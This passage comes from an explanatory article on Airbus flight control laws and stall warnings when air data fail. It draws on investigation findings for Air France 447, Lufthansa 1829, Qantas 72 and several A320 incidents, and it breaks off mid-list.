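Thirty seconds is much stricter than one second, but it would not be enough by itself because ice can disturb a reading for minutes. The procedure therefore depends on the pilots' cross-check.

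Airbus later put part of this procedure into software. EASA (2012) ordered new software for the primary flight control computers of the A330 MRTT, a military tanker and transport version of the A330-200, to stop pilots from engaging the autopilot while airspeed is unreliable. Airbus developed similar software for other A330s and A340s. The flight control computers could now block re-engagement of the autopilot even when two wrong airspeeds happened to agree.

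### From normal law to direct law

The control laws differ in what the sidestick commands and in how much the computers limit the pilot. On the A330 they are as follows:

| Law | Stick forward or back | Stick left or right | Protections that remain | What replaces the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Roll rate | Pitch, bank, load factor, high speed, high angle of attack | Nothing to replace |
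| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Roll rate | Load factor, bank | A nudge away from low or high speed, which the pilot can override; stall and overspeed warnings |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Load factor | As in alternate 1, but without the nudges if the computers have rejected all three ADRs |
| Direct | Position of elevators | Position of ailerons and spoilers | None | Stall and overspeed warnings |
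| Abnormal attitudes | Load factor, without automatic trim | Position of ailerons and spoilers, with maximum authority | Load factor | Enough control to recover from an extreme attitude |

(Ailerons are the hinged surfaces near the wingtips, spoilers are panels on top of the wing, and elevators are the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose.)

In normal law, if a pilot holds the stick fully back without enough thrust to stay level, the aircraft descends, but it doesn't stall.

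Alternate law can feel deceptively like normal law, because pulling the stick back still commands a load factor and the aircraft still tends to hold 1 g when the pilot lets go. But the aircraft no longer has a firm limit on angle of attack, so a pilot who keeps pulling can stall it.

The computers lower the nose as the aircraft approaches the stall warning speed and raise it when the aircraft flies too fast. These nudges give the pilot some help, but they depend on air data. A reversion caused by a different fault, with the ADRs still working, can therefore leave the pilot with more help than one caused by unreliable airspeed.

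In alternate 2 law, the pilot also loses the roll-rate command. Moving the stick sideways now sets the position of the surfaces, so the aircraft's roll rate depends on its airspeed. A pilot who has just lost the autopilot in turbulence has to adjust to this immediately, without a reliable airspeed reading.

The abnormal-attitudes law is for an aircraft already far outside normal flight, for example banked more than 125 degrees. BEA describes it as a form of alternate 2 law. It turns off automatic trim, the function that slowly moves the whole horizontal tail so that the pilot doesn't have to hold the stick. If the flight control computers have rejected all three ADRs, only data from the inertial sensors can trigger this law. The aircraft could then stay in ordinary alternate 2 law at an extreme angle of attack, as long as its attitude was within limits.

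When the flight control computers reject all three ADRs, a "SPD LIM" flag appears beside the speed scale and the marker for the stall warning speed disappears. The pilots still see the current speed on the scale, although the flight controls have stopped using it.

The A320 has one alternate law, where the A330 has two. In this law, sideways stick movements set the position of the control surfaces, as in alternate 2 on the A330. Pitch control changes to direct law when the crew lowers the landing gear, so a crew who lose normal law in cruise may have to adapt to a second change just before landing. The newer A350 keeps the order of normal, alternate and direct law. Its computers can also check the ADRs against a speed calculated without pitot pressure, so they need not reject a correct reading because two wrong ones agree.

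### When the stall warning sounds

In alternate and direct law, the A330 has a stall warning in place of the limit on angle of attack. Pilots hear the words "stall, stall" and then a sound like a cricket, and the master warning light comes on. A flight warning computer triggers these alerts when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold. Vanes on the fuselage measure the angle, so a blocked pitot probe doesn't necessarily affect the warning. But the system also uses airspeed data to set the threshold and to decide whether the vanes' readings are valid.

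The warning computer uses the highest valid angle of attack from the three channels, not the median. One working vane is therefore enough to warn of a real stall, even if the other two have stuck at a low angle. But one vane that wrongly reads high can also set off a warning when the wing is nowhere near stalling. Unlike the voting logic for airspeed, which is designed for accuracy, the stall warning is designed to avoid missing a stall, even if that causes some false alarms.

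The computer chooses a Mach number on the same principle. The warning threshold falls as Mach rises, and the computer uses the highest valid Mach number to set it. If ice has blocked two probes but the third still gives Mach 0.8, the threshold stays at the correct value for that speed.

This precaution fails when all three Mach numbers are too low. The computer then uses the threshold for slow flight, which is several degrees higher, and the stall warning comes late or stops. BEA believes this probably cut a warning short on flight 447, when the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. If no Mach number is valid, the computer uses the threshold for speeds below Mach 0.3. A total loss of speed data in cruise therefore makes the warning less sensitive when the pilots have also lost their protection against a stall.

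The warning stops when all three ADRs measure less than 60 knots. The computers then treat every angle-of-attack reading as invalid, because a vane needs enough airflow to line up with it and could otherwise swing loosely and set off false warnings. An airliner in normal flight never goes that slowly, and even a badly iced probe rarely gives such a reading. At sea-level density, 60 knots corresponds to an impact pressure of about 6 hectopascals, compared with 125 for the A330 in cruise, so a probe would have to lose more than 95% of its impact pressure to read that low.

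A deep stall can produce the same reading without any ice. The aircraft falls steeply while its nose stays fairly high, so the air meets the probes at a large angle and they measure too little pressure. On flight 447 this made the stall warning stop while the aircraft was still stalled. The designers had assumed that a very low speed reading meant the vanes were unreliable, and had not allowed for the stall itself causing that reading.

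On some other types, including the A320, the threshold often doesn't depend on Mach, and the designers set it for low altitude. BEA attributes this to differences in how the aircraft behave as they approach the stall. A false Mach number should not shift the threshold on these types, but it also isn't adjusted for the smaller margin at high speed.

### Why a true warning can look false

In cruise, an upward gust of roughly 6 metres per second is enough to use up the A330's 1.5-degree margin to the stall warning. The warning sounded in nine of BEA's 13 cases. BEA could explain every one by alternate law, cruise speed and turbulence together, and only one followed a distinct movement of the controls. The warning therefore worked as designed, although the gust had often passed before the pilots could react.

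BEA also compared crew reports from 17 similar events and found that the warning surprised the crews and that many thought it was inconsistent with their situation. They had just seen their speed displays go wrong, so another alarm probably looked like part of the same fault.

ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication and stall warning* (2019) describes a flight near Perth on 12 September 2015, in which a Virgin Australia Regional Airlines A320 took off with blocked pitot tubes. The pilots didn't notice the false speeds, but the computers detected them, and at about 8,500 feet the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The aircraft also generated an alert that its air data references (ADRs) disagreed, but the pilots couldn't see it because higher-priority engine alerts had filled the space on the screen, although none needed immediate action.

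The crew took about eight minutes to deal with the ADR alert. By then the probes had recovered and the three speeds matched. On the A320, the same alert covers disagreements in airspeed and in angle of attack, and ATSB (2019) notes that it doesn't identify which. The pilots followed the procedure and compared the speeds to find out. Because the speeds now agreed, the crew concluded that the angle-of-attack sensors were at fault. According to the procedure, such a fault carried a risk of false stall warnings.

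On the approach back to Perth, a stall warning sounded for six seconds. The pilots thought it was false and didn't carry out the stall recovery, but they landed safely. The ATSB found no sign of a fault in the angle-of-attack system. Airbus responded by giving the ADR alert priority over the engine alerts and removing the message about false stall warnings. The investigators advised pilots to respond to a stall warning unless it is absolutely clear that it is wrong.

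BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 4R-ABM operated by Srilankan Airlines* describes a flight that departed with the heater on the first officer's pitot probe out of action, as the rules on flying with faulty equipment allowed. In flight, the crew received an ice-protection alert for the first officer's and standby probes. Later the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, the air data reference units (ADRs) gave conflicting data and the aircraft went into alternate law.

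An overspeed warning sounded, and then a stall warning. The captain's display showed 280 knots at about 33,000 feet, or about Mach 0.79, a normal cruising speed for an A320. The pilots still carried out the stall recovery, declared a mayday and landed at Medan in direct law. BEA's notice is preliminary and does not establish whether either warning was genuine. But the crew had good reason to act on the stall warning, because the displayed speed could have been wrong once the ADRs had disagreed.

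The ADRs also carry angle-of-attack data, which makes it harder to isolate a fault. On the Airbus types that Barthe describes, a crew who can't identify the faulty ADR switch off two and leave the third on to keep the stall warning working. Its speed may be wrong, so they ignore it and fly by set values of pitch and thrust. In a newer version of the equipment, the angle of attack reaches the other systems through the inertial half of each unit, so crews can switch off all three ADRs and still have the warning.

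### The British Airways A320 in July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a British Airways A320 from Düsseldorf was approaching Heathrow when an air data reference (ADR) failure triggered a stall warning, according to BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, which relays the British authorities' preliminary notice. The crew flew the aircraft in alternate law and declared a pan, the urgency call one level below a mayday.

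*An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* (De Vries, 2026) reports that the crew broke off the approach and held while they worked on the problem. On the second approach, another stall warning sounded at 3,000 feet, along with what the AAIB calls a "potentially abrupt recovery manoeuvre". The crew upgraded their call to a mayday and landed with no injuries or damage. Press reports, but not the investigators, say the aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet during the recovery.

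In its latest account, from the end of July 2026, the AAIB had not determined a cause or said that the aircraft stalled. De Vries gives the aircraft's registration as G-EUUN, while a German news report, *AAIB untersucht Mayday-Notfall bei British Airways* (2026), gives it as G-EUUM and describes the "serious incident" classification as provisional.

The AAIB has not said why the aircraft went into alternate law when one ADR failed. If the A320 follows the same logic as the A330, two good ADRs should be enough to keep normal law. Perhaps the remaining two disagreed, or the crew switched one of them off as part of a procedure.

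It is also unclear whether the warnings were genuine. De Vries argues that a stall warning proves little when air data are unreliable, because the computers calculate it from the same data. That would be true if the failed ADR was supplying a false angle of attack, since a single high value can trigger the warning. But if only its airspeed was wrong, the warnings could have been as genuine as the one near Perth. A mistake either way would have been dangerous, because recovering from a stall means lowering the nose and losing height, and at 3,000 feet the pilots had little to spare. The flight recorder may show whether the warnings were genuine if it stored the angle of attack from each channel.

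## Air France 447: what the reversion did and did not do

On Air France flight 447, the reversion worked as designed. The flight control computers detected the iced pitot probes within about a second and changed from normal law to alternate 2 law, which has no firm limit on angle of attack. The aircraft still responded properly to its controls, but it stalled about a minute later and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later, which let the BEA examine the computers' change of law separately from what the pilots knew about it.

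### From the first false speed to the sea

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 (all times are UTC), leaving two copilots in charge of an A330 cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The pilot flying, in the right seat, had 807 hours on the type, and the copilot in the left seat had 4,479. The aircraft was flying through cloud in light turbulence, and at about 2:08 the crew turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather shown on the radar.

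At about 2:10:04 the speeds from air data references (ADRs) 1 and 2 dropped almost together. The autopilot disconnected and the control law changed. The speed from ADR 3 dropped at 2:10:07, and the autothrust then disconnected. The autothrust had been slowing the aircraft slightly, so it left the engines at 84% fan speed when level flight needed about 95%.

A gust rolled the aircraft 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying took over and moved his stick left and back. The stick now moved the roll surfaces directly, and he overcorrected from side to side. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

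The BEA could not establish why the pilot flying kept pulling back on the sidestick. His first pull may have been partly an attempt to regain altitude that the aircraft had barely lost. The drop in measured Mach number had falsely lowered his displayed altitude by about 330 feet, and his instruments may also have shown a descent of about 600 feet per minute. Surprise, concentration on the roll and his earlier wish to climb above the cloud are other possible reasons.

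The aircraft lost speed in the climb because it was converting kinetic energy into height. An aircraft at 461 knots true airspeed, with thrust and drag in balance, loses about 80 knots when it climbs 3,000 feet. Its calibrated airspeed would fall from 272 knots to about 207 knots at 38,000 feet. Flight 447 slowed further, to 185 knots near the top of its climb, because drag also rose with the angle of attack.

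The other copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:49 the pitch was a little above 6 degrees and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. Two seconds later, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back again.

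The angle of attack reached 16 degrees at the top of the climb, about 38,000 feet. By the time the captain returned at 2:11:42, the angle had passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute. Meanwhile, the horizontal tail had moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed.

At 2:14:28 the aircraft hit the sea with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon. It was falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, with a ground speed of 107 knots. Its path therefore sloped down at about 45 degrees, and in still air the angle of attack would have been around 60 degrees.

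### Ice explains only the first minute

The false speeds lasted for a small part of the emergency:

| Airspeed display | Time wrong because of ice | Correct again | Speed then shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 29 seconds | about 2:10:36 | 223 kt |
| Standby | 54 seconds | about 2:11:06 | 185 kt |
| Right (pilot flying) | 61 seconds at most | about 2:11:06 | 185 kt |

The figure for the right display is an upper limit because the flight recorder did not store that speed, and BEA only partly reconstructed it from other computers. The probe for ADR 2, which normally feeds this display, had cleared by 2:10:46 at the latest. But the other copilot had switched the display to ADR 3, apparently to give his colleague a valid speed. ADR 3's probe was still iced, so the switch prolonged the fault.

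Two of the three ADRs were therefore correct at least five seconds before the continuous stall warning began. All three displays agreed by about 2:11:06, around the top of the climb, and the aircraft then fell for more than three minutes. The speeds became invalid again during the fall, this time because of the stall.

For more than three-quarters of the time between the autopilot disconnecting and the impact, ice was no longer affecting the airspeed readings. The pilots had little reason to trust the readings when they became correct again, and nothing on the displays confirmed that they had.

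### What the pilots saw and heard

An Airbus shows failures, and often the actions to take, on a central screen called the ECAM. On flight 447 it listed the consequences of the false speeds, including the disconnected autopilot, the lost autothrust and the change to alternate law. None of the messages identified the cause, even though the flight control computers had a check specifically to detect several iced probes. The screen has only seven lines for these messages, and new ones kept pushing others off it as the other copilot tried to read them out.

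Some of the cockpit information drew attention to overspeed, although the danger was a stall. The ECAM gave a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no minimum. An arrow on each speed scale shows what the speed will be in ten seconds if the trend continues. When the probe for ADR 2 cleared, its speed reading rose sharply, and for several seconds the arrow could have indicated strong acceleration. The stall warning began at about this time.

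The pilot flying may well have thought the aircraft was going too fast. About 50 seconds after the continuous warning began, he said he had the impression that they had speed. He then moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The buffet could have reinforced this mistake, because the copilots' training had associated shaking with overspeed as well as with a stall, although on the A330 buffet occurs only near a stall.

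The cockpit was also very noisy. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning, an alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 seconds and the stall warning for only about two. Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning, and they may not have consciously heard it. Nothing on the screens specifically confirmed it, since the marker for the stall warning speed had disappeared.

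The flight director's crossbars made things worse as they vanished and reappeared. At 2:10:17 they were still set to recover the cruise altitude. When they returned at 2:10:26, they were set to hold a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the aircraft's actual rate at the time, so following them would have continued the pilot's mistaken climb.

At 2:10:47 the crossbars came back with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. They stayed for 53 seconds, during nearly all of the continuous stall warning. Following them could have led the pilot flying to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up, which is also the pitch in the procedure for a stall warning at take-off. BEA thinks the crossbars probably influenced him, but it can't prove that he was following them.

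The continuous stall warning stopped after 54 seconds because the measured speeds had fallen below the 60-knot cut-off. The captain came back just as it stopped. The warning then restarted ten times. When the pilot flying pushed the stick forward, the angle of attack fell, the readings became valid and the warning sounded. At least twice, he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

This was badly misleading for a pilot who didn't know about the 60-knot rule, because lowering the nose brought the warning on and raising it turned the warning off. It probably also made it harder for the captain to diagnose the problem. But it cannot explain why the aircraft stalled, because the warning had already sounded continuously for almost a minute. BEA believes it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned.

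### What earlier crews had done

BEA studied 13 earlier cases, from five airlines, in which A330s and A340s had unreliable airspeed in cruise. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flight envelope. Their altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, although five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet.

Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed does not explain the safe outcomes, because BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed it. The procedure required crews to turn off the autopilot, flight director and autothrust, then fly by set values of pitch and thrust. No crew appeared to switch off the flight directors or set the specified 5 degrees of pitch. In five cases the thrust stayed locked for more than a minute. Four crews misidentified the problem, two of them blaming a disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors.

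There were only 13 cases, and they were selected because they had enough data to study, not at random. Even so, if more than about one crew in five followed the procedure, a random sample of 13 would be unlikely to include none that did.

In a separate comparison of 17 similar events (two of which were also among the 13), crews rarely called for the procedure. Some had trouble choosing a procedure amid so many alarms. Others took its title too literally. They were sure the speeds were wrong, so they did not think a procedure for "unreliable" airspeed applied.

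Another case looks more like flight 447. On 12 November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. They then pushed forward hard in response to stall warnings. Over four minutes the load factor ranged from 1.96 to −0.26, and whenever it was negative, anything loose in the cabin would have floated upwards. But the aircraft's height changed by less than 600 feet. Other pilots had therefore reacted by pulling back, as on flight 447, though it was much more unusual to keep pulling.

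The danger may have been underestimated because earlier incidents ended well. Airbus, Air France and the regulators worked on replacing the probes and considered the remaining risk acceptable because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its flight path, but they did not notice that crews weren't using the procedure.

### The computers were right to drop to alternate law

At 2:10:05, two of the three airspeed readings were false and had fallen at almost the same moment. ADR 3's reading was still correct, but an ordinary vote could have rejected it as the outlier and kept the two false ones. The check for a sudden fall prevented this. About two seconds later, ADR 3's reading fell too, leaving no reliable speed for normal law to use.

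The law that replaced it, alternate 2B, was also flyable. The computers use this version when they have rejected all three ADRs. It stops varying some pitch-control settings with speed and fixes them at their values for the highest permitted speed, 330 knots with the flaps retracted. This is a sensible precaution because a given deflection has the most effect at high speed. BEA says the change hardly affects how the aircraft handles, except that the response can be unusual when it is flying very slowly.

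Investigators recalculated the movements of the elevators and horizontal tail from the pilots' inputs, and the results matched the recordings to the end of the flight. In a separate simulation of the 54 seconds from 2:10:00, they removed the inputs of the pilot flying. The aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude barely changed. A pilot who gently kept the wings level and did little else would have been fairly safe.

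Alternate law had two awkward features. First, the A330's controls give no cue in this law that speed is falling. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot usually has to pull harder to hold the nose up as the aircraft slows, and the position of the controls gives a warning. With too little thrust, an A330 in alternate law can slow to a stall without anyone touching the stick. Second, the tail kept trimming nose-up because the aircraft never reached the attitudes that would have triggered the abnormal-attitudes law.

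Regulators had accepted the missing cue because the aircraft had flight envelope protections. That reasoning is weaker in alternate law, where most of those protections are gone. This is a fair criticism of alternate law, but it doesn't mean that leaving normal law was wrong.

### What a clearer message could have changed

The computers had partly diagnosed the problem when they handed control to the crew, but they did not display the diagnosis. BEA lists the lack of a clear display of the airspeed disagreement among the factors that explain the accident. The crew had learned to rely on the ECAM for an explanation once the flight path was under control, but in this case it did not display one.

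It's less clear how much a better message would have helped. Both copilots recognised the main fact without one. At 2:10:16, eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds, and he then mentioned alternate law and the protections. But they never connected this to the procedure. In earlier events, some crews who knew their speeds were wrong also didn't use it. A message reading only "airspeed unreliable" might have changed little, but one that also displayed the first actions, starting with a pitch and a thrust setting, would have been more likely to help.

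Training made it harder for the pilots to recognise the failure as unreliable airspeed. All three had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the previous year or so, but at below 10,000 feet. In the exercise, the three ADRs drifted by similar amounts, so there were no ECAM alarms, and the pilots had to notice that the speed did not fit the pitch and thrust. Air France pilots told the BEA that they knew the failure was coming. On flight 447 the failure happened suddenly at high altitude and produced a screen full of messages.

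Air France had also split Airbus's procedure in two. The airline's pilots were to carry out the emergency actions from memory only if the false speed dangerously affected the flight. If they judged that it didn't, the rest of the procedure contained no reminder to turn off the automatic systems. A crew in stable cruise could reasonably decide there was no immediate danger and leave the crossbars on.

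### Whether normal law would have prevented the stall

With valid air data, normal law would almost certainly have prevented this stall, because it limits the angle of attack however hard the pilot pulls back on the sidestick. But with valid data the autopilot would probably also have stayed connected, and nobody would have had to take over by hand.

By 2:10:46, ADRs 1 and 2 were both correct and agreed with each other, and the angle of attack was still low. If the computers had restored normal law then, its protection would probably have stopped the pilot from pulling the aircraft into a stall. The investigators did not simulate this, so it is an inference from the design.

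Two airspeed readings can agree and both be false, as they did when two of the 13 earlier crews re-engaged the autopilot. A computer that restored normal law whenever two speeds agreed would have helped flight 447, but on those earlier flights it could have scaled the controls and enforced speed limits using false data. Staying in alternate law was defensible for an aircraft whose only speeds came from pitot probes. Restoring normal law more safely would have required some other evidence of which speeds were true.

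The protections also affected how pilots trained. BEA notes that the flight crew training manual called practice in recovering from unusual attitudes superfluous because the aircraft had protections. The copilots had practised approaches to a stall only in basic training and in one or two A320 simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet, where the margin is larger, and they expected the warning. The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft could not stall. Pilots get very little practice for the rare occasions when the protections are missing, which is a serious drawback of a system that works nearly all the time.

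### Findings on displays, warnings and training

The BEA attributes the accident to a chain of events. The airspeed readings disagreed, the flying pilot's inputs upset the flight path, and the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The other pilot noticed the deviation late, and it was not fully corrected. The crew then did not recognise the approach to the stall or the stall itself.

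The designers' safety case had classed a total loss of airspeed as a "major" failure, on the assumption that pilots would first stabilise the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. BEA concluded that the accident did not bear out these assumptions, and it did not treat the accident as the failure of one unusually poor crew. If pilots are so surprised that they lose control of the flight path, they also lose the chance to diagnose the fault, so both defences fail from a common cause, much as the probes did.

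BEA made 41 recommendations to aviation authorities, on subjects including cockpit design, certification, simulators and pilot training. In its analysis of the displays, BEA questioned whether flight director crossbars should reappear automatically after a fault. It also argued that the stall warning needs a visual signal as well as a sound, and that pilots would benefit from information on angle of attack, energy and how close the aircraft is to its limits.

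It suggests that a stall warning that works at all times, even when measured speed is very low, could help. Removing the 60-knot cut-off could cause more false alarms, but a false alarm in severe icing seems less dangerous than no warning in a real stall, at least when the aircraft is well above the ground.

The report criticizes the lack of practice in manual flying at high altitude and the use of exercises in which pilots know the failures in advance. Better simulators would help only partly. The existing simulators' data covered the known flight envelope, so they could reproduce the first buffet but not a fully developed stall like this one. Air France and Airbus managers also told investigators that surprise is hard to create in a simulator because trainees soon learn the scenarios.

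### The manslaughter verdict

On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of manslaughter and ordered them to pay the maximum fine of €225,000, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the ruling overturned an April 2023 acquittal by a lower court, which had found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident. Both companies said they would appeal.

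Airbus says in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the conviction contradicts the acquittal, the prosecutors' submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. It intends to take the legal questions to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Danièle Lamy, who lost her son and leads the AF447 victims' association, said that justice had "absolutely been done", according to Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026). But Nelson Faria Marinho, who also lost his son and heads a Brazilian association, told AP that he was still not satisfied.

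## When protections stay active on wrong data

On Air France flight 447, the computers detected the false data and withdrew the stall protection. When computers don't detect false data, the protection stays on. It may push the nose down when the aircraft is far from a stall, or do nothing when a stall is close. Both happened on Airbus aircraft between 2008 and 2014, on flights with false angle-of-attack data. On the Boeing 737 MAX, FlightGlobal reports, false angle-of-attack data led an automatic function called MCAS to command repeated nose-down movements.

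### How the protection uses angle of attack

Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) traces low-speed protection to accidents in which crews stalled despite stall warnings. With the protection, a pilot avoiding a mountain should be able to pull the stick fully back and get the most lift the wing can safely give. Engineers tune three angles of attack in test flights. The protection switches on at AlphaProt, and the engines go to full thrust at the slightly higher Alphafloor. The aircraft must not exceed AlphaMax, which is just short of the stall.

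According to the German accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), when the measured angle of attack reaches AlphaProt in manual flight, the sidestick commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. If the pilot releases the stick, the computers move the elevators to bring the measured angle to AlphaProt, or to AlphaMax if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The computers also stop the horizontal tail from trimming any further nose-up.

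AlphaProt and AlphaMax both fall as Mach number rises. The autopilot stays connected until the measured angle of attack reaches AlphaProt plus 1 degree.

If an angle-of-attack vane freezes at an angle above AlphaProt, the computers lower the nose to reduce the angle, but the reading doesn't change, so they keep lowering it. As the aircraft speeds up in the descent, its Mach number rises and AlphaProt falls further below the frozen reading. If AlphaMax also falls below that reading, even full back stick commands a smaller angle than the vane reports. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2014-0267-E* (2014) warns that, in the worst case, full back stick cannot stop the nose from dropping.

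### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people on board. About eight minutes later, as it climbed through 19,500 feet, where the air was −35 °C, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze. The flight recorder shows one stuck at 4.2 degrees and the other at 4.6, while Airbus's analysis puts the frozen value at 4.5.

Nothing happened at first, because AlphaProt was still above the frozen readings. AlphaProt fell as the aircraft climbed and its Mach number rose. Near 31,000 feet the captain noticed that the band marking AlphaProt on his speed scale was rising unusually fast. The copilot, who was flying, reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. Here more speed could only lower AlphaProt further, though accelerating is sensible when the margin above the stall is shrinking.

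He then disconnected the autopilot and briefly pushed the nose down. At the aircraft's speed of Mach 0.675, AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees and AlphaMax was 5.8. The measured angle of attack, 4.5 degrees, was within the autopilot's limit of 5.2, but in manual flight the limit was AlphaProt, so the protection activated at once.

The nose went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, even though the copilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back. After about 45 seconds, with the aircraft descending at 4,000 feet per minute, the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing roughly 4,000 feet.

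The aircraft was now flying at Mach 0.79, and the captain had to hold the stick about two-thirds back to stay level. If the commanded angle rises in proportion to stick movement, and the gap between AlphaProt and AlphaMax was still 1.6 degrees, AlphaMax had fallen to about 5.0 degrees. That left him only about half a degree of control above the frozen reading. At a somewhat higher Mach number, he might not have been able to hold the nose up.

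### Why the good vane lost

The third vane worked throughout but did not affect the protection. BFU explains that the A321's computers use only the first two vanes as long as both pass a consistency check. The check compares each vane's reading with the mean of all three and rejects any vane that differs too much from it.

Two vanes frozen at the same value pull the mean of the three readings towards that value. If both read 4.5 degrees and the good one reads 1.5, the mean is 3.5, which is 1 degree from the frozen vanes and 2 degrees from the good one. The good vane is always twice as far from the mean, so the computers always reject it first. A median would have been no better, because it would have equalled the frozen value. The computers rejected ADR 3, which carries the good vane's data, about a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

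The aircraft's fault messages then misled the technicians trying to help. The crew had checked the airspeed against pitch and thrust and found it correct, but they had found no procedure that suited their situation. They exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who learned that the maintenance system had logged a fault in the third angle-of-attack channel. The technicians suggested looking up the vane readings and, if necessary, switching off ADR 3. The crew switched it off at 8:36. Nothing changed, and they switched it back on.

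The aircraft had automatically sent all three angle-of-attack values to the ground at 8:11. At 8:52 the technicians wrote that the first two vanes might be frozen, and a few minutes later they suggested that turning off ADR 2 might be enough. The crew turned it off at 8:59. The computers had already rejected ADR 3, so this left them with one accepted source and they changed to alternate law, which has no such protection. About 55 minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, the captain could stop pulling and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely at its destination.

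The aircraft was flyable throughout. The crew needed to disable a protection and could do so only by cutting off its data.

### The directives of 2012 and 2014

Airbus and the regulators already knew about this failure. In 2012, all the angle-of-attack vanes on an A330 had become blocked during a climb, and the protection had activated as the Mach number increased. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2014-0103* (2014), the agency suspected the conic plates on which some vanes were mounted, and in early December 2012 it required an emergency procedure to be added to the flight manuals of A330s and A340s fitted with these plates.

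EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* extended this to the A320 family, which includes the A321, on 17 December 2012. EASA had required these conic plates on the A320 family in an earlier directive and now withdrew that requirement. In a bulletin reproduced on a pilots' forum as *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, Airbus told crews to keep one ADR on and switch the other two off if the nose kept dropping even with the stick fully back.

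EASA then ordered airlines to go back to flat plates and, once they had done so, to delete the procedure from the manuals. Deleting it made sense only if the plates being replaced were the whole problem. A mistake in Airbus's instructions led airlines to fit some of the flat plates incorrectly, which introduced a small error in the measured angle. The deletion may explain why the Lufthansa crew found no suitable procedure in November 2014.

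Airbus brought the procedure back a month after that flight, sending it to airlines on 8 December 2014. The next day, EASA made it mandatory on the A320 family, the A330 and the A340, whichever plates the aircraft had. Airlines had to add it to their manuals and inform their crews before the next flight.

The version for the A330 and A340, printed in the Federal Register, applies in two situations:

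1. The nose keeps dropping, pulling back doesn't stop it, and the speed is above the lowest speed that the crew can select for the autothrust (VLS). The crew immediately keep one ADR on and turn two off.
2. The aircraft is in steady, wings-level flight, but the AlphaProt band on the speed scale has completely and permanently covered the band for VLS. The crew again turn off two ADRs, and they must not increase speed.

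The second is an early warning. In steady flight the AlphaProt band should be below VLS, so a band above VLS suggests that the measured angle of attack is wrong. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2017) gives another cue for the A320 family, which is the AlphaProt band moving rapidly by more than 30 knots during a manoeuvre with the autopilot on and the speedbrakes retracted.

The best feature of this procedure is that the crew don't have to work out which vanes have frozen, because turning off any two ADRs forces the reversion. Lufthansa's technicians took most of an hour to identify the problem. But the ADR the crew keep may be one with a frozen vane. The A330 version of the procedure cautions crews about false stall warnings, and a vane stuck at a low angle could also prevent a real one. These risks are clearly worth taking when the crew can't otherwise stop a dive.

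### Qantas flight 72

On the Lufthansa flight, two sensors gave wrong readings, and the flight computers rejected the correct readings from the third. On Qantas flight 72, a single faulty unit was enough to trigger the protections wrongly, even though the other two units worked normally for the whole flight.

An A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of its three air data and inertial units began sending brief false values, or spikes, for all its measurements. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the nose abruptly dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

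The computers' nose-down command lasted less than two seconds and the aircraft lost just 650 feet, but the movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew feared another and diverted to Learmonth, where they landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

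On this aircraft, the flight control computers normally used the average of vanes 1 and 2. According to the full ATSB report, these are on opposite sides of the nose, so averaging them probably cancels errors when the air comes slightly from one side. But a spike from one vane can shift the average a long way. For example, if the true angle is 2 degrees and one vane's channel jumps to 50, the average is 26.

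The designers had therefore added a filter, which failed when the spikes had a particular spacing:

1. Vane 1's value jumps far away from the other two. The computers ignore it and use a value stored in memory for 1.2 seconds.
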